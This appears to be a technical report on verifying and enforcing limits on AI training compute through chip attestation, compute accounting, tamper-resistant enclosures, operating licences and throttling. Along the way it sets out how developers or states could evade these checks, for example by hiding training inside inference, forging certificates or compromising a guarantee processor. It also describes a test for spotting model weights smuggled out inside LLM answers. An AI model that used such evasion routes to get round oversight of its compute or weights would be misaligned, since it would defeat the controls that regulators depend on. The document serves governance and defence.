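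A verifier with a compute graph can tell what type of work the chips did without guessing from their power draw. A graph for ordinary training contains a backward pass and ends with new weights, while a graph for inference leaves the weights unchanged. The verifier can also compare the number of operations in the graph with the chips' counters.

A spot check can take much less computation than the operation it checks. To test whether A × B = C, the guarantee processor can pick a random list of numbers x, multiply B by x, multiply A by the result, and compare the answer with C × x. If C is wrong, the two results will almost certainly differ. The mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds devised this test in the 1970s. For matrices with 8,192 rows and columns, the full multiplication takes about 1.1 × 10^12 operations and the test takes about 4 × 10^8, roughly 2,700 times fewer. As with reruns, the comparison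 has to allow for rounding.

A graph listing every operation in a 60-day run would be enormous, but training repeats the same step many times, so the developer could declare one step and the number of repetitions. This is harder when the operations depend on the data. A mixture-of-experts model uses different parts for different tokens, and a reasoning model may write a hundred tokens or ten thousand. In these cases, the developer would have to declare the possible operations in advance and record what the chips actually did during the run.

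Even an accurate list of operations does not by itself show what kind of work the chips did, because someone could write a program so that part of a forbidden job looked like an odd but harmless part of a permitted one. Baker and colleagues treat working out what deliberately obscured code does as a central unsolved problem for checks on the chip.

A restricted software framework would avoid some of that problem. Developers would have to build their jobs from approved components, each with a known purpose and way to check it, and the chips would block or report anything else. The verifier would then have to understand a few hundred components instead of any program an engineer might write.

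Requiring approved components would reduce flexibility, because AI companies constantly rewrite low-level code to get more work out of their chips and would have to wait for approval of each new component. Petrie and Aarne want their system to have little effect on how developers work and to raise few false alarms, and a short list of approved components would make both goals hard to meet. One compromise would be to require the framework only for large jobs and let researchers run whatever they liked on small clusters with little connection to the rest of the site.

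### Accounting for every chip

Even if the verifier checks every declared job, the developer could be running others. Compute accounting is meant to rule this out by explaining how all of the chips' capacity was used. The developer's 20,000 chips provide about 175 million chip-hours a year. The developer declared 140 million for inference and 35 million for training, and the verifier would want evidence for all of them, including any hours when chips were idle.

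In the scheme Baker and colleagues describe, some of this evidence could come from workload certificates, which are signed records of the code, model and data behind a job. The verifier can use a certificate to identify what ran and decide which tests to apply, without seeing the code or data. *Governing Through the Cloud* rejects the simpler alternative of giving cloud companies direct access to their customers' code and data. If all the certificates were trustworthy, guarantee processors could combine them to support the claim Petrie and colleagues have in mind, that no model above the threshold has ever been trained on a particular set of chips.

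A certificate shows that a job ran, but the chip might have been doing something else as well. So the verifier compares the certified work with an independent measure of the chip's total work. O'Gara and colleagues suggest meters for clock cycles or other signs of activity, ideally inside a trusted execution environment. Baker and colleagues also consider power meters outside the chip, which could work with existing hardware.

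The comparison depends on knowing how fast the declared work could have run. Suppose the developer certifies a set of jobs and says they kept the cluster busy all year at 40 per cent utilisation. If its engineers could run the same jobs at 50 per cent, they would finish in 80 per cent of the time. In the remaining 20 per cent, the cluster could perform about 6 × 10^25 FLOP of hidden work, and a hidden model could pass the limit in 19 months. To rule this out, the verifier has to estimate the best utilisation a skilled team could achieve. Baker and colleagues also list this among the unsolved problems.

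Inference leaves an even larger gap. Memory speed usually limits how fast a model writes an answer, so many of the chip's arithmetic units are mostly idle. A second program could use them for training while the model served customers, and every chip-hour would still have a genuine inference certificate. Kimpson's monitor flagged all three such runs in his experiments, but the one that most resembled ordinary inference was only just above the alarm threshold.

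Energy might seem to give a firmer total, since no operation is free. The trouble is that the energy per operation varies. Kimpson and colleagues, in their study of covert computing, found that an A100 used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for each 16-bit operation, depending mainly on the numbers it was multiplying. If a developer's declared work is cheap but could plausibly have been expensive, the difference can pay for hidden operations:

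hidden operations ≤ (declared operations × uncertainty in energy per operation + uncertainty in idle energy) ÷ energy per hidden operation

Extra 8-bit operations can use as little as 0.51 picojoules each. When the declared work fills 42 per cent of the machine's capacity, the uncertainty about that work could hide operations equal to 0.90 of the capacity, and the uncertainty about idle power could hide another 0.26. The power meter therefore cannot rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's capacity. The figure can exceed one because a chip performs 8-bit operations twice as fast as the declared 16-bit ones.

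This is a worst case, and real programs may not be able to reach it. In a test, Kimpson and colleagues hid 41% of a machine's work, using 8-bit filler rather than a training run. They did not study the example cluster, but the same share of its work would be more than 2.5 × 10^26 operations a year.

The verifier could reduce the uncertainty by repeating the declared work on its own hardware and measuring the energy. The worst case would then fall from 1.16 to about 0.34, or to 0.059 with further assumptions about the hidden work and the idle power. But the verifier would also have to know the clock speed of the developer's chips during the original job, because voltage changes with clock speed. Without knowing it, a rerun would hardly improve on the power meter alone, and Kimpson and colleagues know of no deployable way to find it out.

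### Recomputing the answers

The developer says that most of its computing was used for inference. To test that claim directly, the verifier could choose some of the answers that customers received and check whether the declared model would have produced them. However, a language model's answers are partly random. For each token, the model calculates the probability of every possible continuation, and the software then draws one at random.

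The randomness comes from a formula that starts with a number called a seed, so anyone who knows the seed can repeat the draw. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) turns this into a test. A separate verification server runs the declared model on the same prompt with the same seed and estimates how likely each token in the answer was. Most tokens should match exactly. Rounding occasionally changes the result of a close draw, so the test allows mismatches that rounding could explain but flags tokens the model had almost no chance of choosing. Because the server already has the complete answer, it can process the tokens together, which is faster than writing them one at a time.

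The method was designed to stop thieves from smuggling a model's weights out of a data centre inside its answers. In tests on the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B, it limited hidden data to less than 0.5 per cent of the outgoing information, with a false alarm rate of 0.01 per cent. A theft that would otherwise take about a day would take more than 200 days.

For compute accounting, the same test could confirm that the declared model generated the answers in the developer's records. Inference takes about two operations per weight for each token, so a model with 400 billion weights would have to process 250 trillion tokens to account for the 2 × 10^26 FLOP that the developer attributes to customers. The verifier could test a random sample of those tokens. The customers would not need to be real, because chips that the developer used to generate fake conversations would still have spent that time on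 inference.

The calculation is less conclusive in practice, because utilisation during inference is often far below 40 per cent. At 10 per cent, the same chips would process about 60 trillion tokens. Even if every token passed the test, the verifier would still have to find out whether the rest of the chips' arithmetic capacity had been idle or used for training.

### Where inference becomes training

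Every check described so far treats training and inference as different kinds of work, but reinforcement learning combines them. The model makes many attempts at a problem, such as a mathematical proof or a piece of code. A program or another model scores the attempts, and the chips adjust the weights to make successful ones more likely. Making the attempts is inference, and it can take up much of the training run.

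Suppose writing the attempts takes 80 per cent of a training run's computation and updating the weights takes 20 per cent. The developer could then correctly declare 80 per cent inference and 20 per cent training, even though the whole site was training one model. A classifier's results would match the declaration, and the declaration would also pass the test with fixed seeds, since the declared model did write the attempts.

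This mistake could lead the verifier to conclude wrongly that the developer kept its promise. For example, training a model might take 8 × 10^25 FLOP in ordinary training and then another 4 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning, divided in the same way. If the verifier counts only the work that looks like training, the total is 8.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is within the limit. Including the attempts brings the total to 1.2 × 10^26, which is over the limit.

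Snapshots could expose some of these runs. During reinforcement learning, the chips that generate the attempts regularly receive new weights, whereas a model that serves customers may stay the same for weeks. But a developer can also generate all its data with a fixed model and train on it later, in which case the weights on the inference chips would never change.

The two uses differ in where the output goes, since answers to customers leave the building while training data stays or comes back. A log that travels with the data, like the interlock's, could therefore be more useful than a label for each chip.

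Even that record might have to stay open to revision for years, because a company may save its customers' conversations and decide much later to train on them. The chips were doing ordinary inference when the conversations took place, and no measurement taken then could have shown that the conversations would be used to train another model.

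## Proving compliance and protecting the proof from tampering

A verifier who checks a usage record years later needs to know that it came from the developer's chips and that nobody has changed it. A digital signature can show both. The chip signs the record with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. If somebody alters even one digit, the check fails. A valid signature shows that someone signed the record with the right key, but the record could still be false.

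### From the chip to the verifier

Suppose the developer with 20,000 chips trains a model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP and wants to certify that the total is below 10^26. No existing product could issue that certificate. Petrie and Aarne propose that guarantee processors in the flexHEG design build the certificate in stages, each of which requires the verifier to trust something different.

| Stage | What happens | What the verifier has to trust |
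|---|---|---|
| Identity | The factory gives each device a private key and publishes the matching public key | That nobody kept a copy of the private key, and that every key on the list belongs to a genuine device |
| Start-up | The device checks the signature on its firmware before running it | Whoever signs the firmware, and the circuit that checks the signature |
| Usage record | The device counts operations and signs the count | The meter and its physical protection |
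| Merging | Devices exchange their logs and combine them | Every device that handled the model's data |
| Final claim | A device compares the total with the limit and signs the answer | The program that makes the comparison |

The H100 already has the first two stages in some form. Ansari reports that Nvidia fuses keys into the chip during manufacture and that the chip accepts only signed firmware when it starts (secure boot). The chip can also produce an attestation report, which a trusted execution environment (TEE) on the server's main processor verifies.

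A domestic regulator might accept Nvidia's own list of public keys, but a rival state would worry that the list included keys for devices that existed only in software, which could sign anything. Petrie and Aarne suggest that every party monitoring the factory publish a list, so that outsiders can compare them. Checking the hardware is harder. Baker and colleagues call untrusted suppliers a severe problem for security features on AI chips, and call matching a scanned chip to its published design an open research problem. The guarantee processor, which is small and has a published design, would be easier to check. Inspectors could scan finished devices at random, or the makers could use reprogrammable chips, whose regular structure might make hidden changes easier to spot.

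A signature on firmware identifies who approved it, but old firmware with a known flaw has a valid signature too. Many devices therefore store the lowest version number they will accept and refuse anything older. The verifier can also check the firmware by comparing its hash in the attestation report with the hash of a version it has examined.

The developer might also submit a genuine certificate from last year. To prevent this, the verifier can send a new random number with each request and have the device include it in the signed answer.

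### Keeping everything else secret

The merged log would reveal how many chips trained the model and how much each one did, so the guarantee processor would release only a signed yes or no, tied to a hash of the model.

Petrie and Aarne compare this arrangement to a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical way to convince someone that a claim is true without revealing anything else. A purely mathematical proof would not require the verifier to trust the device's calculation, but Ansari notes that Shavit judged such proofs too inefficient for large training runs. With a guarantee processor, the calculation takes little computing power, but the verifier has to trust the hardware.

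Yes-or-no answers can reveal a secret total if the verifier chooses the questions. A verifier that knows the total is below 10^26 FLOP could ask whether it is below 5 × 10^25, then, if not, below 7.5 × 10^25, and so on, halving the range each time. Ten answers would narrow the total to within about 10^23 FLOP. The device should therefore answer only for limits that both sides agreed on beforehand.

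The developer will also want to know that the certificate contains no hidden message. Petrie and Aarne would give the certificate to the chip's owner, who could read it before deciding whether to pass it on to the verifier. A refusal, however, would make the verifier suspicious.

A verifier that receives only a yes on compliance has nothing to re-examine if it later doubts the meter. To address this, the device could sign a hash of the full log, and the developer could keep the log on site. Inspectors could then read it after an incident, as investigators do with an aircraft's black box. Petrie and Aarne also suggest giving regulators the logs after a fixed delay, when the developer's methods are too old to be worth stealing.

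### What TEEs can attest today

Today's commercial TEEs could provide parts of this chain without a guarantee processor. Intel's older SGX protects a single program, while its newer TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, the simulated computer in which a cloud customer's software runs. Ansari considers TDX more relevant than SGX to AI governance because it could in principle enclose an entire training job on a server.

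Nvidia's version, Confidential Computing, extends the protection to the accelerator. Together with a TEE on the server's main processor, an H100 can attest that it is a genuine Nvidia chip running approved firmware and that the server loaded particular software. A developer could use this to show that it ran a specified safety test on a model and got a specified score. But the attestation does not include a trustworthy count of the chip's operations.

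Support for large training runs has lagged. According to Petrie and Aarne, Nvidia's early-access software for the TEE worked in April 2025 on a single server with an AMD or Intel processor, but not across several servers or with Nvidia's own Grace processor. A year later, Ansari wrote that the technology did not yet support jobs on several GPUs, but relied on a source from 2025. Nvidia had already announced in January 2026 that its Vera Rubin racks would protect data across all 72 of their GPUs.

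The developer's H100s are an older generation and would fill 2,500 eight-chip servers. Even if every server could attest to its own software, the verifier would still have to combine 2,500 reports and find out which servers had exchanged data. The interlock's merged log would supply this information, which TEEs alone do not provide.

Physical access is a more basic problem. Nvidia built these features for cloud customers who share hardware with strangers and do not want the cloud company to see their data. In compute verification, the party being checked owns the building, and its engineers can open any server. Petrie and Aarne note that Nvidia does not claim its system can withstand sophisticated physical tampering. In a report on hardware mechanisms that Ansari quotes, RAND concludes that the H100's protections "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack".

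TEEs also fail without anyone opening the machine. Ansari cites a series of attacks on SGX, including Foreshadow and Plundervolt, to warn that these systems are hard to secure. Academic researchers reported further failures in 2025, including attacks that used physical access to extract attestation keys from commercial TEEs. Someone with such a key can sign a report for a machine that has no protection, and the verifier will see a valid signature.

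Petrie and Aarne still think TEEs might be good enough for domestic regulation, where a company would struggle to hide a major effort to break them. For a treaty, they would use TEEs as a stopgap, together with seals, separate sensors and intelligence agencies looking for signs of cheating.

### Enclosures that show tampering and enclosures that respond to it

A tamper-evident enclosure leaves a trace when someone opens it. It could consist of little more than numbered seals and continuous video. Nuclear inspectors already use both, and most data centres have the cameras. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adapting existing methods to AI servers would take two to ten person-years, and that deployment would be possible in one to three years. Researchers have found ways to defeat some Cold War seals, but an operator would find it hard to defeat thousands of seals in a working data centre without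 anyone noticing.

A tamper-responsive enclosure has to detect an intrusion as it happens. One method is to run a fine conductor back and forth through the walls and measure its electrical properties, which change if a tool cuts or displaces it. Other sensors can detect lasers, radiation, and sudden changes in voltage or temperature. A battery keeps the sensors working when the power is off. When they detect an attack, the device erases its keys, and it may also destroy the accelerator, for instance with a voltage surge from charged capacitors.

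The simpler enclosure may suffice for checking past use. If inspectors find a broken seal on one of the developer's chips, they can reject that chip's certificates and demand an explanation. The developer keeps a working chip but loses its evidence of compliance, which is a serious loss for a company or government that wants to appear honest.

Suppose the developer has agreed that its chips will block the training of any model past 10^26 FLOP for the next five years, but changes its mind in the second year. It could cut the seals in front of the inspectors, remove the guarantee processor and continue training. The seals would reveal the tampering but not prevent it. To make the commitment binding, the enclosure has to disable the accelerator before anyone can separate it from the processor that enforces the limit.

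Erasing keys is also necessary when the enclosure protects secrets, because a thief could copy a model's weights before an inspector finds the broken seal.

Even for checking past use, the value of seals depends on how often someone inspects them. If the developer opened its enclosures the day after an inspection and the next one came 30 days later, the full cluster could perform about 2 × 10^25 FLOP before anyone checked. That is a fifth of the 10^26 limit, but a model that had already reached 9 × 10^25 would pass the limit in about 15 days. Video and a regular "all OK" signal from each device could alert inspectors sooner, if the developer could not fake them.

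A physically unclonable function (PUF) offers a compromise. It derives a secret key from tiny irregularities in a piece of hardware, such as a conducting mesh in the enclosure wall. Damaging the wall changes the measurements, so the device can no longer reconstruct the key or sign certificates. A PUF needs no battery, but deriving the key may take seconds, and some attacks require a response within milliseconds. The accelerator might also work without the key. Designers could prevent this by encrypting its firmware with the key, but Petrie and Aarne point out that one leaked copy of the firmware could then unlock every chip of that type.

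Automatic destruction would also destroy working chips after a false alarm. If one enclosure in a thousand raised a false alarm each year, the developer would lose 20 working H100s a year, whereas a false alarm from a seal would require only an inspector's visit.

### Security ratings, cooling and repair

Makers of bank and government security hardware already build enclosures of this kind. The North American standard for such hardware, FIPS 140, has four levels. The table gives their main physical requirements in simplified form.

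| Level | Physical protection |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary commercial components |
| 2 | Seals, coatings or locks that show tampering |
| 3 | A strong enclosure that erases keys when someone opens a cover or door |
| 4 | Sensors that detect penetration from any direction and erase keys at once, with protection against abnormal voltage and temperature |

A level 2 device shows evidence of tampering, and devices at levels 3 and 4 also respond to it. That response protects secrets, so even a level 4 rating would not show that an accelerator stops working after an attack. A binding limit on future use would need a further test to show this.

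In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four level 4 devices on sale, from IBM and Private Machines. Nobody had publicly broken their enclosures, but it was unclear whether they would withstand an attack by a state. The makers reveal little about how their defences work, which Petrie and Aarne think is because secrecy is common in hardware security. A treaty partner would want to study the design before trusting it, but publishing the design could help an attacker. Security chips are much smaller than AI servers and produce much less heat, so nobody could simply put an accelerator in one of these enclosures.

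Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat. If the protective layer lies between the chip and its cooler, it has to be very thin and conduct heat well. If it surrounds both, air or liquid has to pass through it. Petrie and Aarne suggest letting air through a metal foam that has no straight path for a tool, and monitoring the foam's shape by radio. In a liquid-cooled system, a closed loop could carry heat to an exchanger in the wall of the protective layer, so that no coolant would cross it.

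Repairs may be a bigger problem for enclosures than heat. Meta's training run for Llama 3 used 16,000 H100s and was interrupted 466 times in 54 days. Meta attributed 78 per cent of the unexpected interruptions to hardware, which is around six hardware faults a day. At that rate, a fault would occur about every seven years inside an enclosure holding one chip, about once a year inside one holding an eight-chip server, and about ten times a year inside one holding a 72-chip rack.

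Some of these faults would not require anyone to open the enclosure, but larger enclosures need more visits. An inspector would have to attend each repair and reseal the enclosure, or the developer could use repairs as cover for tampering. To reduce these visits, Petrie and Aarne propose including spare chips in each enclosure so that it can keep running after several have failed. Spare chips suit Nvidia's racks, in which every chip connects to central switches, better than Google's grids of TPUs, where one dead chip complicates the routes between the others. Larger enclosures do have the advantage of being easier to design, because they can follow the standard dimensions of a server or rack instead of the details of each chip.

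### How many enclosures to inspect

Random sampling works for enclosures much as it does for jobs. If the developer hid a run of 10^26 FLOP by opening 8,000 enclosures, 40 per cent of the total, and inspectors recognised skilled tampering one time in five, each random inspection would have an 8 per cent chance of exposing the tampering. After 36 inspections, the chance would be 95 per cent.

Missing chips weaken this calculation, because the developer could report the enclosures it had opened as lost or scrapped. Inspectors would therefore have to treat more than a few losses as suspicious.

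Sampling works much less well if the developer can cheat with a single device. Suppose the developer extracted the key from one guarantee processor and used it to sign a false log showing almost no operations for a finished model. The cluster could then load that model and train it for another 8 × 10^25 FLOP. Every other meter would be accurate, and the year's total would appear to come from two permitted models instead of one forbidden model. Inspecting 300 of the 20,000 enclosures would have a 1.5 per cent chance of finding the compromised processor.

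Evidence from outside the chain of signatures could expose this. The verifier could ask the developer to rerun the start of the second run, where the weights should be random but would instead be those of a trained model.

### A company, a criminal group and a state

How much protection the chain needs depends on who wants to break it. The table combines Ansari's three levels of attacker with Petrie and Aarne's account of the threats.

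| | Company | Criminal group | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely aim | To exceed a limit without losing its reputation | To use restricted chips or steal a model | To break a treaty secretly, or to abandon it openly |
| Resources | A few trusted employees | Commercial laboratory tools | Hundreds of specialists in secret, thousands in the open |
| Most realistic attack | Altered firmware, disguised work, a few opened devices | Electrical attacks on selected chips | A backdoor in the design or factory, or expert tampering |
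| Protection needed | Secure boot, seals and random inspections | A hardened enclosure that erases keys | Joint oversight of manufacture, inspections and intelligence, plus self-disabling chips if limits must bind |

Petrie and Aarne expect a company that cheats to involve only a few people, because any of them might become a whistleblower. But they also note that dozens of Volkswagen employees worked on the technical changes the company used to cheat in emissions tests. A regulator therefore shouldn't assume that someone will quickly expose a large conspiracy.

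The details of the circuit matter when defending against criminal groups. An attacker can sometimes learn a key by measuring a chip's power use or electromagnetic emissions while it signs. One proposed design uses thousands of tiny security blocks of about 40,000 transistors each, and Ansari doubts that they would have room for defences against this. A single guarantee processor in an enclosure could have much stronger defences.

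Ansari argues that modifying thousands of chips one by one would be too expensive even for a state, so a backdoor that affects a whole production run is the greater danger. But Petrie and Aarne argue that a state that openly left a treaty would no longer have to hide, and once it found an attack that worked, it could set up a production line to repeat it. They think states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, but nobody has published a good estimate of the cost per device. If each chip took a laboratory one day, 8,000 chips would take one laboratory 22 years, or fifty laboratories just over five months.

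For states, Ansari recommends the standard that nuclear inspectors use, which is that an attack should leave evidence that someone can find later. This is a reasonable goal for verification, though it offers little protection against a state that no longer cares about leaving evidence. O'Gara and colleagues consider protection against well-resourced attackers, potentially including states, an open research challenge.

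Baker and colleagues propose a scheme with six largely independent layers, so that it doesn't rely on any single device. The layers are on-chip security, network taps, analogue sensors, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. A state that had corrupted the chip factory would still have to defeat the sensors and keep its own engineers quiet.

### Signatures that nobody can replace

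An enclosure protects a private key from someone holding the device, but not from an attacker who can calculate the private key from the public key, which every verifier has. Signature schemes rely on that calculation being too difficult to carry out. Anyone who finds an easier way can forge records for all 20,000 chips without entering the building.

In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) reported that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies described no immediate threat to the public and said that the findings do not affect the US government's standards for post-quantum cryptography, which aims to resist quantum computers. They did not name the algorithms, so outsiders cannot tell whether the weaknesses affect the signatures on any AI chip.

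Most software can switch to a new signature scheme through an update, but the root of trust, where the attestation chain begins, often cannot. The circuit or code that checks a chip's first piece of firmware has to be permanent, or an attacker could replace it. If its signature scheme fails, an attacker can sign false firmware and the chip will accept it. In *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, a report on advice from the National Security Agency (NSA), gHale (2026) notes that such components may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase and may require costly replacement hardware. Stern (2026) had recommended in March that all new hardware at least be upgradable to full quantum resistance, which would probably require a quantum-resistant signature at the root of trust.

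Some metering proposals do not meet that standard. In the design with thousands of small blocks, each block would check signatures with ECDSA, a common scheme that a large quantum computer could break. The public keys would be part of the circuit. Petrie and Aarne prefer quantum-resistant signatures for the guarantee processor and cite existing work on using them in secure boot.

Newer schemes carry risks too. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes an AI-discovered attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The attack affected no production systems, but a chipmaker that had built HAWK into its silicon could not easily have fixed the problem. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, concludes that being able to change algorithms matters more than confidence in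 any one of them.

For the permanent part of a chip, designers could require two signatures based on different mathematics, so an attacker would have to break both. This would take more space on the chip, which again favours a separate guarantee processor over thousands of tiny blocks.

A separate processor would also be easier to replace. The developer could fit new ones to its existing H100s, whereas a fault in the accelerator's own circuits would remain in use for years, until new chips replaced the old ones. Inspectors would have to supervise the swap, because a developer could use it to get rid of a log that showed a violation.

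Old records also need protection, because once a signature scheme is broken, a forger can produce a signed record with any date on it. A verifier can guard against this by collecting a hash of each log while the scheme is still secure. It could then use the hash to recognise the genuine log years later, even if the signature can no longer be trusted.

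## Throttling, licensing and blocking use

A signed log can prove a violation afterwards, but preventing one requires stopping the chips. A regulator cannot rely on sending them an order to stop, because the developer controls every cable into the building and could block it. Petrie and colleagues conclude that the only reliable remote off-switch is an operating licence that expires. The chip works only while its licence is current, and the regulator stops it by not issuing the next one. Blocking messages doesn't help the owner, because a chip that receives no new licence stops anyway. This also applies to a smuggled chip in a shielded room with no internet connection, which a stop signal could not reach.

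The drawback is that failures now stop chips instead of leaving them running. If the regulator's office burns down or the network fails for long enough, honest owners also lose the use of their chips.

### A licence counted in clock cycles

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, designed the simplest version he could, a firmware update for chips that owners already have. The licence is a small file containing a chip's identity number, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, all signed by the regulator. Once the chip has checked its own firmware at start-up, it goes through these steps:

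1. It looks in its permanent memory for a licence.
2. It compares the identity number in the licence with its own, so that an owner cannot run thousands of chips on one licence.
3. It checks that the licence number is higher than any it has used before, so that an old licence will not work twice.
4. It checks that the allowance is a sensible number and that the signature matches the regulator's public key, which is part of the firmware.
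5. It permanently records the licence number as used and adds the allowance to its meter.
6. It subtracts cycles from the meter as it works. At zero it halts and looks for another licence, and if it finds none it refuses all computation.

For an H100 running at 1.8 GHz, a licence for 30 days of continuous work would need an allowance of:

1.8 × 10^9 cycles per second × 86,400 seconds × 30 days ≈ 4.7 × 10^15 cycles

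If the chip is idle half the time and the meter doesn't count idle cycles, the same licence lasts 60 days. But the owner would have to keep the chip switched on for all 60, because in this design a chip loses the rest of its allowance when the power goes off. Switching the chip off for a repair after ten days of continuous work would waste two thirds of the licence. Using the interlock's merged log would waste still more, since the operator has to switch an accelerator off before each clean count.

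Smaller licences would waste less, but the chip has to record every one it uses. Petrie suggests keeping that record in the one-way memory that also stores the oldest acceptable firmware version. This memory may have only tens or hundreds of spare bits. If each licence took one bit, 100 bits would last about eight years with 30-day licences and less than two years with weekly ones. A chip without suitable memory could instead send the regulator a new request containing random data each time it started, and would need an answer before it could do anything.

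Petrie chose clock cycles because every accelerator can count them and because the aim was only to switch chips on or off. Licences measured in clock cycles still put a useful cap on the developer's computation. With one 30-day licence per chip, 20,000 H100s can perform at most 5.1 × 10^25 FLOP in 16-bit formats, about half the limit of 10^26 FLOP. The regulator would therefore have at least one renewal date before any model could pass the limit, and four if the cluster ran at 40 per cent utilisation. The regulator could not tell from the licence how the developer had divided the work among models, so it would need other evidence to decide whether to renew.

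The switch also acts slowly. If an inspector discovered a violation the day after the regulator issued new licences, the cluster could keep running for another 29 days and perform about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. An owner who had saved up unused licences could continue for longer. To prevent such stockpiling, Petrie would have chips attest that they had used their old licences before the regulator issued new ones.

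Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take three months and a more robust version would take six. He concluded from Nvidia's documentation that the H100 already had the necessary features, including signed firmware and protection against reinstalling old versions. The developer's existing chips could in principle receive the update, but the design would remain vulnerable to physical attack. CNAS proposed starting with chips exported to places where buyers often divert them. More than two years later, Ansari still graded hardware off-switches as lacking a working prototype.

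### What happens when the licence runs out

O'Gara and colleagues call the last part of a licensing system the throttling action, meaning whatever the chip does when it has no valid licence. It need not stop the chip completely. RAND's version, as Ansari reports it, would reduce the chip to 1 per cent of its performance. The developer's cluster would then do the work of 200 H100s and need 40 years to reach 10^26 FLOP, but its engineers could still run small jobs while they resolved the licence problem. Slowing chips is less effective against someone who has a very large number of them. At 1 per cent, the 450,000 chips that smugglers reportedly took into China in 2024 and 2025 would still do the work of 4,500.

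If a chip checks its licence in only one place, an attacker has only one check to defeat. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) therefore proposes spreading the check over thousands of small security blocks. Each block does a simple but essential task, such as sending data left or right according to the data's address, and stops working without its own licence. Since an error in any part of the chip spoils the computation, an attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would add about 0.5 per cent to an H100's transistor count.

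To renew its licence, a block generates a random number and the regulator signs a licence that is valid only for that number. The block does not need to remember old licences, because they will never match a new number. But the regulator would have to sign far more licences, because the developer's 20,000 chips would contain 200 million blocks. Renewing them all daily would take about 2,300 signatures a second. The blocks would also have to be built into the chip from the start, so they could not help with existing H100s.

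Petrie proposes mixing several kinds of block so that no single flaw could unlock a chip. One kind uses no cryptography. The factory stores 10,000 secret bits in the block and gives the regulator a copy, and each licence must supply 50 of them, chosen at random. After 100 monthly licences, an eavesdropper would have seen at most half of the secret and would have to guess about 25 of the next 50 bits. Trying all of the roughly 34 million possibilities would take about a year if the block allows one attempt per second.

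All of these mechanisms restrict everything the chip does, but with the flexHEG design, the guarantee processor could block only the operation that would break the rule. If the developer tried to merge two models that had each taken 6 × 10^25 FLOP to train, the chips would block the merge because the result would exceed 10^26 FLOP. Both models and every other job on the cluster would keep working. This is much fairer to the owner than a halt, but it requires a correct count for each model. If a stray message inflated a model's total, the chips would block legitimate work.

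Bandwidth limits restrict how well chips work together rather than how fast each one runs. Ansari describes a proposal to hold communication below 1 gigabyte per second outside an approved group, or pod. The proposal grew out of a request for comment by the US Bureau of Industry and Security. RAND calls a similar arrangement a "fixed set". Sending a copy of the 400-billion-weight model over one link at that speed would take 13 minutes, compared with less than a second over NVLink. If a training run made a million such exchanges, they would take 25 years.

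A fixed set needs no license renewals, so nobody has an off switch to misuse after the sale. It also doesn't restrict work inside the pod. But hardware often fails in large clusters, and O'Gara and colleagues list how to securely replace a broken chip in a pod as an open question. Ansari found no published analysis of which bandwidth limit would prevent the largest training runs while allowing legitimate scientific computing. Al Ramiah and colleagues concede that training methods that need less communication make any such limit less effective.

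| Mechanism | What the owner can still do | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Cycle licence | Nothing until a new licence arrives | Secure firmware and memory |
| Fallback to 1% | Small jobs | A licence check and a speed limiter |
| Security blocks | Nothing until new licences arrive | New chips and a steady supply of licences |
| Blocking one operation | Everything that keeps to the rule | A correct count for every model |
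| Bandwidth limit | Anything that fits inside the pod | Control of every link out of the pod |

### Two commercial precedents

Chip companies have already sold processors that restrict what their owners can do. O'Gara and colleagues note that Intel On Demand customers buy licences to unlock some features of a chip they already own. According to Ansari, RAND cited it as a commercially viable product similar to its own scheme. Intel On Demand shows that a company can manufacture, sell and support such chips. It is weaker evidence that an operating licence would be secure, because a developer who defeats one might gain a model worth billions of dollars, whereas defeating Intel's lock saves a customer only the price of a feature.

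Nvidia's restriction on cryptocurrency mining was closer to a rule check. In 2021 Nvidia began selling gaming cards that detected Ethereum mining and cut its speed by about half. Within weeks, Nvidia mistakenly released a test version of its driver that removed the restriction. Ethereum stopped using mining in September 2022, so the restriction no longer had a purpose.

Petrie thinks an operating licence would probably be simpler to build than the mining limiter, since the chip does not have to distinguish between kinds of work. The mistaken release is still a warning, because a manufacturer could just as easily sign faulty licensing firmware.

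### Who signs the licences

Whoever holds the signing key can decide whether the developer stays in business. Petrie would not give that decision to the chip's manufacturer, which might avoid refusing a licence for fear of bad publicity, although the manufacturer could deliver licences that a regulator had approved. Between states, several governments could share the decision. If a licence needs signatures from any k of n governments, then:

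refusals needed to stop a chip = n − k + 1

With five governments, the options are:

| Signatures needed for a licence | Governments that must refuse to stop a chip | Keys a thief must steal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 |

Requiring a signature from only one of the five governments protects chip owners best, because all five would have to refuse before the chips stopped running. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests this option as a safeguard against abuse. But it also lets any one government keep a favoured company's chips running after the others have refused. Requiring all five signatures gives each government a veto over everyone's computing. Petrie and colleagues also mention this arrangement, as a way to hold governments accountable to one another.

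A licence can single out one company or one chip, but a ruleset (the rules that a guarantee processor enforces) normally applies to everybody, so its writers have less scope to target anyone. They could still write rules that in practice slow only the kind of chip one country uses. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect major states to insist on a veto over changes. They say that if a change needs k of n votes, a state must hold n − k votes to block it, but the correct number is n − k + 1. For example, if a change needs four votes out of five, a state with one vote can be outvoted by the other four.

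In the basic design, all members of a small group of major states must approve every change. Adding approvers makes abuse less likely but slows the process, and the state least worried about a risk can stop the others from acting on it.

### Updates that expire

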